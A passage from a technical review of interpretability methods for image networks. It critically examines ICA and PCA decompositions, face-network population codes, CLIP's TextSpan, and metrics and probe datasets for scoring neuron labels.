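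ICA with 16 components recovered all seven attributes in each layer. PCA with 16 components recovered five in the first layer, where it missed frequency and the contrast between green and red. In the second layer, it missed only the green-red contrast.

Agreement with a reference is encouraging because the two approaches start from different evidence. The manual study relied on inspecting one unit at a time, whereas the decomposition uses the joint activity of the whole layer and no information about the families. The main directions of variation could have cut across the families or had no simple description.

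But the test mostly measures how many expected attributes turn up, and gives little information about what else is there. The researchers set no expectations for the units that the manual study had left uncategorised in either layer, or for most of the families that first appear in the second layer. A method that recovered all seven attributes would get the same result even if most of its 16 components showed something unexpected or nothing recognisable.

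The researchers also compared versions of their method by checking them against the hypothesised attributes. Since those attributes helped them choose the method, the final method's agreement with them isn't an independent test. Applying the finished procedure to another network that someone else had already sorted would be more convincing.

Work on language models supports the preference for ICA over PCA. In *ICA Lens*, Liu and Han (2026) tested how well a few components could identify a given concept in text, and ICA consistently did better than PCA. They conclude that a non-Gaussian distribution is a better sign of an interpretable direction than high variance. This is a problem for the definition of a tuning dimension, which depends on variance, because the directions that are easiest to name may not account for most of the activity.

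### Reading images by eye

All of these successes depend on someone recognising a change in a row of pictures. Dey and colleagues were aware of the risk of confirmation bias, so they published the images they had interpreted, along with an interactive viewer. This lets others disagree with their interpretations, but it doesn't remove any bias from them. They don't report using readers who were unaware of the expected answers.

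Random directions would have been another useful control. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) included this control in a study of activations from models trained on satellite data. The study used sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite an activation vector as a few active features from a large dictionary. The learned features matched far fewer known land types than the original units did, so they seemed more specific. But features from a dictionary of fixed random directions were just as specific, so the specificity came from allowing few active features, not from learning the right ones. Similarly, readers might see a change of frequency or colour along many arbitrary directions in the first layer of InceptionV1, which would make the ICA results less impressive.

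Dey and colleagues also state that no quantitative metric exists for the validity of a tuning dimension. They could only judge whether an attribute was present or absent, so they could not express that a component was mostly angle with some frequency mixed in. In *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) later measured how much accuracy AlexNet loses when they remove components. This measures how important a component is, but not whether its label is right.

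Newer tests with known answers do give numerical scores. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) generates artificial activations from known directions and measures the share of those directions that match a learned direction closely enough. This score wouldn't work for the Gabor bank as it stands, because the researchers chose the filters' angles and frequencies but didn't choose a direction in activation space to represent "angle".

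A score for groups of directions suits a circular attribute better. *Guided Group Featurizers (GGF)* (2026) compares a factor's true contribution to the activations with the contribution rebuilt from a group of directions. The score is 1 for exact recovery and 0 if the rebuilt version is no better than the factor's average. All 128 factors in its artificial data, including nonlinear ones, scored above 0.90 in each of three runs. But the method assigns factors to groups, so these scores don't show that it could discover the factors unaided.

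Success on artificial data may not carry over to a real network. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that such a test shows recovery only for data generated by the same process. It also describes a benchmark in which models reconstructed the activations more accurately without recovering the true directions. The Gabor bank has the same limit, since it contained 28 filters of one type and three attributes, while even the first layer of InceptionV1 contains several types of unit.

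In deeper layers, the procedure becomes slower and harder to check. Interpreting one component took about two minutes, and each layer after the first two has at least 192 units, so interpreting as many components as units would take one person more than six hours per layer. The larger problem is that the units in these layers are more complex and varied, so Dey and colleagues had no clear hypotheses to compare with the results. They suggest using images with labelled concepts to quantitatively link components to specific visual concepts.

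ICA itself may also fit deeper layers less well. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that classical ICA assumes independent sources and as many sources as the data has dimensions, whereas a network may represent more features than it has units, and those features may depend on each other. For example, dog snouts and dog ears tend to occur together in photographs.

The fitting can also fail. When Liu and Han applied standard ICA to a million activation vectors from each layer of GPT-2 Small, a language model, it reached a stable answer in only 2 of 12 layers. They got usable results in 10 layers by scaling every vector to the same length and accepting a fit once most of its components had stabilised. Scaling removes differences in overall activation strength, so it would erase an attribute that changes only that strength, as contrast does in the example of four units.

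## Variance, accuracy and legibility of principal components in trained networks

Dey and colleagues studied InceptionV1 no deeper than its second layer, and their only measure was whether a reader could find an expected attribute. Their later study of AlexNet covers every layer and compares principal components with single units on three numerical tests. An early version of the AlexNet study formed part of *Studying CNN representations through activation dimensionality reduction and visualization* (Dey, 2021), a master's thesis whose main advance over the InceptionV1 work is a simpler way to visualize a component.

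Dey and colleagues want an explanation to be both complete, meaning that it accurately reflects what the network does, and interpretable, meaning that people can understand it. The equation for a layer's output is perfectly complete but almost impossible to interpret. Descriptions of single units are popular because they seem easy to follow, but Dey and colleagues argue that in AlexNet these are less complete and less interpretable than descriptions of principal components.

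The tests use PCA, although ICA had recovered more of the expected attributes in InceptionV1. PCA has the advantage of ranking its components by the variance they explain, so in a layer with thousands of units, a reader with limited time can start with the components that explain the most. The tests compare principal components only with units, so they don't show whether ICA would have done even better.

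### Real patches along a component

The researchers again place evenly spaced points along each component. For each point, they now search the photographs for the patches whose activation vectors lie nearest to it, instead of synthesising an image. Each patch is as large as the layer's receptive field, the part of the picture that can affect a unit. In AlexNet's last three layers, the receptive field is the whole picture.

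Suppose a patch has scores s₁, s₂, …, s_d on the components, measured from the average. Its squared distance from the point with score t on the first component is

(s₁ − t)² + s₂² + … + s_d²

A good match therefore has the right score on the first component and near-average scores on all the others. Choosing the patches with the highest s₁ would ignore the other scores, so the patches might differ in ways unrelated to the first component.

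Unlike the cosine measure used for synthetic images, the distance also depends on the length of the activation vector. This helps only partly in the earlier example of four units and lines at 0.5 or 1.5 times normal contrast. At the low end of the contrast component, faint lines are nearest, with a squared distance of 0.5 against 8.5 for strong lines. At the high end, faint and strong lines tie at 4.5, because strong lines also have larger scores on the two orientation components. In general, the method tends to select patches that are close to average on every other component. There may be no such patches at the ends of a component, so the nearest photograph could be a poor match.

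### Forty-two components or 2,782 units

Much of AlexNet's activity lies along a small number of components. In fc1, the first of its three fully connected layers, Dey and colleagues needed 42 components to explain 80% of the variance. When they used single units instead, they needed the 2,782 with the highest variance, about two-thirds of the layer's 4,096, to explain the same share.

The first k components must explain at least as much variance as any k units, because each unit is itself a direction in activation space and PCA chooses directions that maximise explained variance. The comparison is therefore informative only about how large the difference is.

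If all units in fc1 had equal variance, 80% would take 3,277 of them. The actual number is not much lower, so no small group of units holds most of the variance, and the large gap must come from correlations between units. These correlations need not be strong. If d units have equal variance and every pair has the same correlation ρ, the first component explains

(1 + (d − 1)ρ) / d

of the total. With 4,096 units and a correlation of 0.1, that is 10%, about 410 times the share of a single unit. So the units in fc1 rise and fall together in a fairly small number of patterns. This doesn't mean that the layer has 42 attributes, since one circular attribute can take up several components.

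The figure of 2,782 also puts the units at a disadvantage, because it counts only each unit's own variance and ignores how well one unit's response predicts another's. For the four orientation units at constant contrast, two components explain all the variance, while two units explain only half of it by this count. But the four units form two opposed pairs, so one unit from each pair is enough to predict all four responses exactly. A fairer count for fc1 would let the chosen units predict the rest by regression, and would almost certainly give a smaller number.

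### Removing components from the network

To test whether the network uses these directions, Dey and colleagues ablated them one after another and measured the network's top-1 accuracy on ImageNet. They did this from highest to lowest variance and also in reverse. For most layers, removing the highest-variance components reduced accuracy more than removing the highest-variance units.

Nothing in PCA guarantees this result, because PCA uses neither the image labels nor the weights of later layers. Suppose the next layer multiplies each activation vector by a weight matrix W. Fixing the score on a component v at its average then changes the product by a mean squared amount of

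λ‖Wv‖²

where λ is the component's variance. If Wv = 0, removing the component has no effect, however large λ is. AlexNet is more complicated because it sets negative responses to zero before passing them on. The researchers sampled activations before that step, so the variance they measured includes differences among negative responses that never reach the next layer. A component made up mostly of such differences would rank highly and matter little.

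The formula also suggests that the comparison favored components. Removing 42 components from fc1 takes away 80% of the variance, but 42 average units hold only about 1%. The larger drop in accuracy could therefore be due to the amount of activity removed, rather than anything special about the components' directions. Comparing the effects of removing 42 components and 2,782 units would separate the two explanations, since both remove the same share of the variance.

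Plausible candidates can still fail an ablation test. *Much Easier Said Than Done* describes ablations in AlexNet and three other image classifiers, where removing highly selective units reduced accuracy only slightly, and only in some cases. Selectivity and average activity together predicted the losses better than selectivity alone. A unit with a clear preference may therefore contribute little to the output, and the same could be true of a component with an obvious label.

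### Telling an ordered row from a shuffled one

For the third test, Dey and colleagues showed 22 people two versions of the row of pictures for each component or unit, one in the correct order and one shuffled. The participants had to pick the one that changed coherently from left to right, so guessing would give 50% accuracy on average. They did better with components than with units in every layer, and the difference was largest in conv2 (the second convolutional layer), fc1 and fc2.

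This test has a correct answer, fixed in advance and independent of anyone's hypothesis, unlike the interpretations of the InceptionV1 pictures. It is also easy to score and to repeat with other networks.

But recognising that pictures are in order is easier than naming the attribute that orders them. A participant could choose correctly because the pictures get brighter, even if their texture and subject also change. Two participants could both choose correctly while having different attributes in mind. Most people could probably also pick out the ordered row for the first component of the four orientation units and still mislabel that component "orientation".

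The method for choosing patches may also have favoured components over single units. In the distance formula above, a single unit in fc1 contributes one term out of 4,096. Moving the target along that unit's axis changes only this term, so nearly the same set of near-average photographs could be the closest matches at every point. The row would then hardly change, and people could not tell its order. A high-variance component contributes a much larger term, so its row is more likely to change visibly. This explanation is an inference from the procedure, not a finding of the study. It fits the large differences in fc1 and fc2, the layers with the most units, but doesn't explain the large difference in conv2, which has far fewer units. Low-variance components would make a good control. If people find their rows as hard to order as those of single units, the advantage comes from variance and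 not from PCA's choice of directions.

The study's online viewer also shows components for two residual networks, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, and for a vision transformer, ViT-B/16. The three tests cover only AlexNet, and Dey and colleagues limit their advice to "networks like AlexNet".

### Identity, gender and viewpoint in a face network

Readers who see pictures arranged along a component must judge for themselves what changes. If the images are labeled, researchers can instead calculate how strongly each attribute affects each component. Parde, Colón and colleagues (2021) did this in *Closing the gap between single-unit and neural population codes* for a 101-layer face-recognition network trained on 5.7 million images of 58,020 people. They removed the final layer and studied the 512 units before it, whose responses serve as the network's description of a face.

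The test set contained 22,248 images of 3,531 people, taken under varied conditions. An earlier version of the study, *Single Unit Status in Deep Convolutional Neural Network Codes for Face Identification* (Parde, Hill and colleagues, 2020), also gives the number of images as 22,357, but only 22,248 matches its counts of female and male faces.

Parde and colleagues first asked how many units each attribute requires. They drew random subsets of 256 units, 128 units and so on down to 2, with 50 draws at each size, and tried to predict three attributes from the responses:

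- For identity, they compared pairs of images by cosine similarity, about 31 million pairs in all. Their measure of accuracy, the AUC, is the probability that a random pair showing the same person is more similar than a random pair showing different people. Guessing gives 0.5.
- For gender, they fitted a linear classifier, a weighted sum of the units that best separates the two groups. They trained it on 3,231 people and tested it on the other 300, then repeated this with different groups of 300 until they had classified every image.
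- For viewpoint, they used linear regression with the same kind of split. The network averages its responses to each image and its mirror image, so the regression could predict only how far a face was turned from the camera, not whether it was turned left or right.

Identity required very few units. The AUC was close to 1 with all 512 units, 0.95 with 16, 0.80 with four and 0.72 with two. Gender classification was 91.1% correct with all the units, compared with about 57% for always answering "male", and accuracy fell steadily as the subsets shrank. Viewpoint required the most units. Predictions came within 7.35 degrees with all 512 units but were no better than chance with 32.

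Identity seems to survive such cuts because each unit carries different information, rather than because all the units carry the same information. Weak correlations between units support this explanation, with 95% of pairs falling between −0.17 and 0.17. A small random set of units can then describe a face well.

| Attribute | Average share of a unit's variance | Units with a significant effect | Components with the largest effects |
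|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 69.1% | 100% | the first components |
| Gender | 0.45% | 71.5% | about 2–10 and 164–202 |
| Viewpoint | 0.20% | 54.7% | about 220–230 |

The shares in the table are the variance explained by each attribute, as defined in the first section. With 3,531 people and about six images of each, some of the variation between their averages is due to chance. Even if identity had no effect, it would appear to explain about 16% of the variance. The standard correction reduces identity's share from 69.1% to about 63%, which is still far more than the other two attributes explain. Identity's share includes gender's, because all images of a person have the same gender label.

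"Identity" is also a different sort of attribute from orientation or hue, because we can know that responses differ from person to person without knowing which properties of a face make them differ. Parde and colleagues doubt that those properties have simple names at the level of single units.

### Attributes separated by variance

The attributes' effects were more orderly across principal components than across units. Parde and colleagues calculated the effects of the three attributes on each of the 512 components and found that each attribute's effect peaked at different components (see the last column of the table). They then predicted the attributes from 30 neighbouring components at a time. Identification was most accurate with the leading components, while gender and viewpoint were predicted best from the ranges where their effects were largest. A second face-recognition network with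 a different design gave the same results.

The researchers also compared each component with the direction that best represents each attribute. Identity was concentrated in roughly the first 150 components, gender in components 150 to 200 and viewpoint in those after 200. The attributes therefore appear to occupy separate subspaces, ordered by explained variance. The researchers think this is partly because the network was trained only to tell people apart.

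The order is less tidy than this makes it seem. Gender also has a strong effect on components 2 to 10, and the analysis of directions plays this down. The reason lies in how the researchers obtained the directions. Linear regression gives component j a weight proportional to

corr(sⱼ, y) / √λⱼ

where sⱼ is the score on the component, y the attribute and λⱼ the component's variance. If two components are equally correlated with viewpoint but one has a hundredth of the other's variance, it gets ten times the weight. The gender classifier behaves in nearly the same way. Both directions therefore lean towards low-variance components. The identity directions are averages of a person's activation vectors, so they lean towards high-variance ones. The effects on individual components don't have this bias and are the better evidence. They support the separation of viewpoint from identity, but they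 place gender at both ends of the range.

Ranking components by variance would hide some information, such as viewpoint. Someone who looked only at the first 42 components of AlexNet's fc1 would probably learn little about viewpoint, yet the layer as a whole holds enough information to estimate the angle of a face to within a few degrees. Viewpoint accounts for too little of the variance to meet the definition of a tuning dimension.

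### Three attributes in every unit

Parde and colleagues tested whether any unit specialised in one attribute by measuring the cosine similarity between each unit's axis and each component. For all 512 units, the similarities were spread evenly over the components, so each unit mixes the components related to identity, gender and viewpoint. A unit tuned to viewpoint would instead have lined up with the components that carry viewpoint.

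An even mixture of directions doesn't produce an even mixture of responses. If cⱼ is the cosine between a unit and component j, the unit's variance is

Σ λⱼcⱼ²

With 512 components and an even spread, each cⱼ² is about 1/512, so the components with large λⱼ make up most of the sum. This explains how a unit can combine all three attributes and still respond almost entirely to identity, and why gender and viewpoint had no significant effect on many units. The claim that every unit mixes the three is based on these angles, and in some units the effect of gender or viewpoint is too small to measure.

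A neuroscientist who recorded from these units one at a time would probably call them tuned to identity and conclude that the network had discarded information about viewpoint. Parde and colleagues use this example to question how neuroscientists interpret single neurons in the brain's face-processing areas. They argue that a neuron's low responses are as much a source of information as its high ones, and that its place in the population matters more than its preferred face.

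The top layer of a face network may be an extreme case, however. Its users compare faces by the cosine similarity of their activation vectors, which stays the same if all the vectors are rotated together. Identification therefore gives no reason for meaningful attributes to line up with individual units. Most layers of AlexNet, by contrast, set each unit's negative responses to zero, and the effect of this operation depends on which directions the units represent.

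In *Face identity coding in the deep neural network and primate brain*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022) give single units a larger role. They found a subset of units in a face-recognition network that were selective for identity and could also distinguish new faces. Manipulating the network showed that these units were important for recognition. The two studies are compatible, because a unit can be selective for identity and useful for recognition while still carrying a little information about gender and viewpoint. Measuring that information in the selective units would show how much these units differ from the mixed units that Parde and colleagues describe.

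## Describing dimensions in words and scoring the descriptions

Parde and colleagues could calculate how gender and viewpoint affect each component because their photographs were labeled with both. Without such labels, a person or a program has to describe each component in words, and someone then has to test the description on new images.

### Where labels come from

The simplest procedure is to look at images and write down what they have in common. Dey and colleagues used images from the full range of a component's scores, but many studies use only the highest-scoring images. People also supplied the labels in work on the classifier VGG-16 and in a comparison of 162 models, both described in later sections.

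Software can replace the reader if annotators have already outlined the concepts in a set of images. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, describe how the best-known program of this kind, Network Dissection, labels a unit. It marks the image positions where the unit's response is in its top 0.5%, compares them with the outlines of each concept, and chooses the concept with the highest

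IoU = (area in both) / (area in either).

This score, "intersection over union", is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no overlap. Later versions also try combinations such as "cat OR dog". None of these programs can find an attribute that the annotators didn't mark.

Language models avoid that limit. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025) list several such methods in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*. MILAN trains a small network to describe a unit's top images, and Describe-and-Dissect uses existing language models for the same task. MAIA is an agent that can also generate or edit images before describing the unit. CLIP-Dissect uses a model trained on images and text to choose a word for the unit from a list of candidates.

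### What the top images leave out

Most of these methods rely on the strongest responses. To see how that can go wrong, suppose a component follows the amount of long fur in a picture, and we show the network 100 images:

| Images | Number | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Long-haired dogs in close-up | 10 | 10 |
| Long-haired cats, bears and fur rugs | 20 | 6 |
| Smooth-coated dogs | 10 | 0 |
| Everything else | 60 | 0 |

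The ten images with the strongest responses all show dogs, so a reader who saw only those images would probably write "dog". Seeing the cats and rugs in the middle of the range, or the smooth-coated dogs at the bottom, would correct the mistake.

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, found that unit 136 in the last block of ResNet-50, an image classifier, responds most strongly to snow and skiing, but its weaker responses are mainly to dogs and similar animals. Methods that used only the top images missed the dogs. Unit 140 responds to birds across its response range, although the kind of bird changes.

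They also measured how much the top images matter to the network. They set each unit's response to zero in turn and recorded how the network's accuracy and loss (a measure of its error) changed on each of 50,000 photographs. The 15 images that activated a unit most, which are all that MILAN uses, accounted on average for 0.258% of the unit's total effect. The top tenth of images accounted for 31% and the top half for 77%. Each of those 15 images matters about nine times as much as an average image, but 15 are too few for a description of them to cover much of what the unit does.

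La Rosa and colleagues address the same problem by sorting a unit's non-zero responses into clusters, from weakest to strongest, and finding a separate label for each. Their early experiments showed that changing the threshold changes the label, and that weak and strong responses tend to correspond to different categories of concept. Labelling every cluster makes the description long. With five clusters and three concepts in each, a reader has to make sense of 15 concepts for one unit.

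### TextSpan: starting from the words

All the methods so far begin with a unit or a direction and then look for words to describe it. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) introduces TextSpan, an algorithm that starts with a pool of sentences instead. It selects those along which the network's activity varies most, so every direction it returns already has a label.

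CLIP consists of one network for images and one for text. Training moves each image's output vector towards the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions, so images and text end up in a shared space. To classify an image, CLIP compares its vector with those of sentences such as "An image of a Chihuahua" and picks the closest.

The image network here is a vision transformer. Its attention layers contain several heads, each of which gathers information from the patches of the image and gives some patches more weight than others. The final image vector is a sum of what the layers add, and each attention layer's part is a sum over its heads:

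image vector = Σ c(layer, head) + the other parts.

Each c has as many numbers as a sentence's vector, so we can compare the output of a single head with a sentence.

Gandelsman and colleagues first checked which parts of a model matter by replacing their direct contributions with averages over many images. Doing this for all the MLPs, the layers that alternate with the attention layers, lowered the ImageNet accuracy of a model called ViT-L only from 75.25% to 74.12%. Doing it for all but the last four attention layers also made little difference, so they labelled the 64 heads in those four layers. Earlier layers still affect the result by feeding the later ones, but the method doesn't measure these indirect effects.

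For one head, let c₁, …, c_K be its outputs for K images and let r₁, …, r_M be the vectors of M candidate sentences. TextSpan first projects the sentence vectors onto the space that the head's outputs occupy, then repeats four steps:

1. For each sentence j, compute the dot product ⟨r_j, c_k⟩ for every image k, and take the variance of these products across images.
2. Choose the sentence with the largest variance. Call its vector r.
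3. Remove that direction from every output, replacing c with c − (⟨c, r⟩ / ‖r‖²) r.
4. Remove it from every sentence vector in the same way.

After m rounds there are m sentences, and the parts removed in step 3 add up to a reconstruction of the head's output. The aim is to maximise

(1/K) Σ ‖Proj(c_k − c̄)‖²

where c̄ is the average output and Proj is the projection onto the chosen sentences' vectors. PCA solves the same problem when any direction is allowed. With a fixed pool of sentences there is no such formula, and choosing one sentence at a time gives only an approximate solution.

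### Two rounds with small numbers

Imagine a head whose output has two numbers. After we subtract the average, its outputs for four shirts are (3, 1) for red with stripes, (3, −1) for plain red, (−3, 1) for blue with stripes and (−3, −1) for plain blue. The total variance is 9 + 1 = 10. The pool has three sentences:

| Sentence | Vector | Variance, round 1 | Vector left | Variance, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
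| "A red object" | (1, 0) | 9 | (0, 0) | 0 |
| "A sunset" | (0.8, 0.6) | 6.12 | (0, 0.6) | 0.36 |
| "A striped object" | (0.28, 0.96) | 1.63 | (0, 0.96) | 0.92 |

In round 1, the dot products with "a red object" are 3, 3, −3 and −3, which gives the largest variance, 9. Removing this direction leaves outputs of (0, 1), (0, −1), (0, 1) and (0, −1). In round 2, "a striped object" gives the largest variance, and the two sentences together explain all the variance. Without the removal, the second choice would be "a sunset", which mostly repeats what "a red object" already captures.

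At the second choice, what remains of "a sunset" points in exactly the same direction as what remains of "a striped object", so either would explain the last unit of variance. TextSpan selects "a striped object" only because more of that vector is left and step 1 doesn't divide by the vector's length. The resulting direction is the remainder, (0, 0.96), but it is labeled with the original sentence, whose vector is (0.28, 0.96). The more a sentence overlaps with earlier choices, the less exactly it describes the direction it labels.

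### Heads for shape, colour and location

For some heads in ViT-L, the top sentences share an obvious theme. The researchers named these themes themselves:

| Theme | Some of the top descriptions |
|---|---|
| Shape | semicircular arch, isosceles triangle, oval |
| Colour | charcoal grey, sepia, red |
| Counting | six subjects, four people, the number 10 |
| Geographical location | Arizona desert, Rio de Janeiro, Seoul |
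| Type of place | urban park, subway station, home interior |
| None apparent | police car, Laos, alpine chalet |

Heatmaps gave some support to individual labels. When Gandelsman and colleagues traced the "isosceles triangle" direction back to the image, the patches with triangles contributed most. The "counting" label for one head is less certain, because its sentences mix numbers of people with written numerals. Testing the head on pictures of one to ten identical dots, with no digits, would show whether it responds to quantity.

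The pool of sentences may make some themes look clearer than others. ChatGPT wrote the first sentences, and the researchers then asked it for more examples of patterns they had noticed, such as colours and letters, which brought the total to 3,498. A head that varies with colour therefore has many matching sentences, while a head that varies with something missing from the pool can only get a mix of unrelated ones. Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that a head may have no clear theme because the pool lacks matching sentences, because the head follows no coherent property, or because it makes sense only in combination with other heads.

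To test how much the sentences capture, they rebuilt each of the 64 heads from 60 sentences and replaced the rest of the model's direct contributions with averages. Accuracy on ImageNet was 72.77%, compared with 75.25% for the intact model. The averaging accounts for some of that small loss.

Each head's output in ViT-L has 768 numbers but can vary along only about 64 directions, because the model divides 1,024 internal numbers among 16 heads. Reducing the output to almost any 60 distinct directions within that space would therefore keep most of it, whatever sentences were paired with them. A better sign that the sentences matter is that, at every set size from 10 to 60, they preserved more accuracy than common English words or random vectors did.

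### Removing a misleading background

The most practical test of the labels used Waterbirds, a set of images that combine photographs of birds with backgrounds of land or water. The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds, and models often go by the background, so they make more mistakes when a waterbird appears on land. Gandelsman and colleagues read the sentences for each head, picked out the heads that seemed to represent location, and replaced their contributions with averages. They then measured accuracy on the worst of the combinations of bird and background:

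| Model | Unchanged | Ten random heads removed, best of five tries | Location heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 45.6% | 52.3% | 57.5% |
| ViT-L | 47.7% | 57.7% | 72.9% |
| ViT-H | 37.2% | 37.0% | 43.3% |

The result for ViT-L is good evidence that the location labels picked out heads that carry information about the background. It is stronger evidence than a match between words and pictures, because the researchers changed the network and saw the effect they would expect if the labels were right. The effect is much weaker in the other two models, and ViT-H remains below the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers also tested the location heads as a group, so a few wrong labels could go unnoticed.

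### Extensions to other models

Reading every head's sentences takes time. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) automates this step for several versions of CLIP. A person names the shared property for five heads, and ChatGPT uses these as examples to name the rest.

Most vision networks have no text encoder, so TextSpan can't compare their heads with sentences directly. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (2024) extends the approach to other vision transformers. Such extensions must link the network's activations to a space that contains text, and errors in that link can produce wrong labels even when the decomposition is correct.

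In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) apply a similar algorithm to models that generate text, including the language part of models that caption images. Instead of sentences, they use the vectors the model uses to turn its internal state into words. Each round picks the word whose vector best matches the part of a head's outputs that earlier words don't explain, then recalculates the weights of all the words chosen so far. They can also restrict the words to one topic, such as colours, and calculate how much of the variance in a head's outputs those words explain. This scores each head on an attribute chosen in advance, whereas with TextSpan a reader has to identify the theme.

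As a check, Basile and colleagues took the eight heads (0.8% of the total) that scored highest for country names in the language model Mistral-7B and reversed the sign of their outputs. Performance fell noticeably on questions whose answer was a country and more gradually on other questions. Changing random heads had no significant effect. This experiment used a language model, so it doesn't show that heads in an image encoder specialize in the same way.

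### Predicting responses from a description

A good description should let someone who has never seen a unit's responses predict them for new images. Oikarinen and Weng turned this idea into a score for vision models. They write a description as a weighted list of concepts and predict the response to image x as

s(x) = Σ wᵢ P(conceptᵢ | x)

where P is the probability that the concept is present. SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP, estimates these probabilities. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses over a large set of unseen images, including those that hardly activate the unit.

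In the fur example, both "dog" and "long fur" fit the top ten images perfectly. Across all 100 images, the correlation with the responses is 0.40 for "dog" and 0.96 for "long fur". Squaring the correlation gives the share of variance in the responses that the best linear prediction from the label explains, which is 16% for "dog" and 91% for "long fur".

Oikarinen and Weng's own labelling method, Linear Explanations, is designed to predict a unit's responses accurately over their whole range. It fits a weighted sum of concept probabilities to the unit's responses on 70% of the images, with a penalty for using many concepts. It then builds a short list by adding one concept at a time until the improvement becomes too small. A unit might be described as "3 × dog + 2 × cat". The researchers kept 20% of the images for scoring.

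For the last block of ResNet-50, the average correlation was 0.09 for MILAN, 0.12 for Network Dissection, 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect and 0.38 for Linear Explanations. Much of Linear Explanations' lead comes from using several concepts. When the later study by Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues limited it to one concept per unit, its score fell to 0.24. But the 15-concept descriptions from La Rosa and colleagues' method scored only 0.15. The annotated images behind those descriptions lack many of the animal species that ImageNet models distinguish, which probably lowered their score.

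A stricter test replaces a unit's real responses in the network with the predicted ones. The score is 1 if the network's loss on each image stays the same, and 0 if the predictions do no better than using the unit's average response. Linear Explanations scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02, so even the best of these descriptions captured very little of what the network uses from a unit.

Oikarinen and Weng suggest that scores may be low because the descriptions are poor, because SigLIP judges the concepts badly, or because the units have no simple description. They believe the last cause is a large part of the problem. In *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2026) similarly criticize scores for sparse autoencoder features for mixing the quality of the description with how interpretable the feature is. A score of 0.2 might come from a bad label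 for a simple feature or from the best possible label for one that has no simple description.

### Human ratings across the full range

Using one model to judge another's labels is cheap, but the judge may share the labeller's mistakes. Human ratings avoid this problem, though they cost much more. *Beyond Top Activations* (Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that having people check one description against 50,000 images would cost about $600.

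Most concepts are rare, so checking a random sample doesn't solve the problem. If a concept appears in one image in a thousand, a sample of 180 will probably contain no examples. The researchers therefore used SigLIP's estimate and the unit's response to identify the images likely to affect the correlation most, and sampled those more often. To avoid biasing the result, they gave each image less weight the more they had raised its chance of selection.

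Rating errors are also a serious problem for rare concepts. The paid raters were wrong about 23% of the time. Suppose 10 of 1,000 images contain a concept. A single rater would find about 8 of them but also wrongly mark about 228 others. Even a majority vote among three raters would leave about 133 false positives if their errors were independent. The study instead used Bayes' rule to combine the ratings with a prior estimate of how likely the concept was to be present. Together, the two techniques reduced the cost to $2.16 per description.

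The main experiment covered 100 units in ResNet-50 and 100 in a vision transformer, with five labelling methods and one concept per label. Linear Explanations did best, but its correlations were only about 0.2, or about 4% of the variance. MAIA and Describe-and-Dissect, which use large language models, did no better than simpler methods. Their descriptions were often too specific to the top images, and their quality varied more from unit to unit.

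The ranking depends partly on SigLIP, which supplied both the prior estimates for the ratings and the concept probabilities that Linear Explanations uses. When the researchers gave every image the same prior probability, Linear Explanations still came first, but its lead over CLIP-Dissect was no longer statistically significant. The low scores are a more secure finding than the ranking because they held for every method.

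These experiments scored single units, but the procedure needs only one number per image, so it would work equally well for principal components. Applying it to AlexNet's principal components would show whether the ones that people found easier to put in order are also easier to describe.

### Changing the probe images

All these methods need a set of images, known as a probe dataset, to find or test a label. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, examined how the choice of probe dataset affects the labels. They used Network Dissection to label the same 123 units of a scene classifier twice, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from the Pascal dataset. The two labels were very different for 60 of the units. Unit 239, for example, was labeled "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

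Ramaswamy and colleagues checked whether such units respond to both things, and found that the label from one dataset usually scored below the threshold Network Dissection normally uses when tested on the other. The labels may differ partly because the datasets contain different things. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images, so a method using ADE20k is unlikely to assign the label "dog".

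Directions were no more stable than labels. For each of 32 concepts, the researchers used two datasets to fit two directions in activation space, each being the one that best separated images with the concept from images without it. Both directions separated the images well, but their cosine similarity was below 0.1 on average, so they were nearly perpendicular. Many directions can separate the same two groups in a space with many dimensions, so a direction that separates the images well isn't necessarily how the network represents the concept.

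Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training data. They also question whether the concepts are suitable. For example, the classifier's bathroom class was easier to learn than "toilet", "shower" and the other concepts that one method used to explain it, so it is doubtful that the network recognises a bathroom by first recognising those objects. Long lists of concepts are also hard to use. In a study with 125 people, participants recognised 72% of the relevant concepts in an image when the list had 8 entries, but 57% when it had 32.

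A later paper offers a partial answer to the problem of probe data. Yan, Oikarinen and Weng (2025), in *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove limits on how far a label's score on the probe images can differ from its true score. Suppose there are N candidate concepts and n random images, and the score is accuracy, the share of images on which the unit is active exactly when the concept is present. With probability 1 − δ, every concept's measured score is within

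r = √( log(2N/δ) / 2n )

of its true score, so the chosen label is at most 2r worse than the best one available. With 1,000 concepts, 10,000 images and δ = 0.05, r is 0.023.

Accuracy is a poor score for rare concepts, however. In one of Yan and colleagues' simulations, a unit is active on 5% of images and a concept appears in 0.1%. The label's accuracy is 95%, although fewer than 2% of the images that activate the unit contain the concept. A label that applied to no image would be equally accurate. AUC, the chance that an image with the concept activates the unit more than one without it, doesn't have this fault, but its limit, r, is much wider for rare concepts. With the same 10,000 images and a concept in 0.1% of them, r is 0.73, which rules out almost none of AUC's range from 0 to 1.

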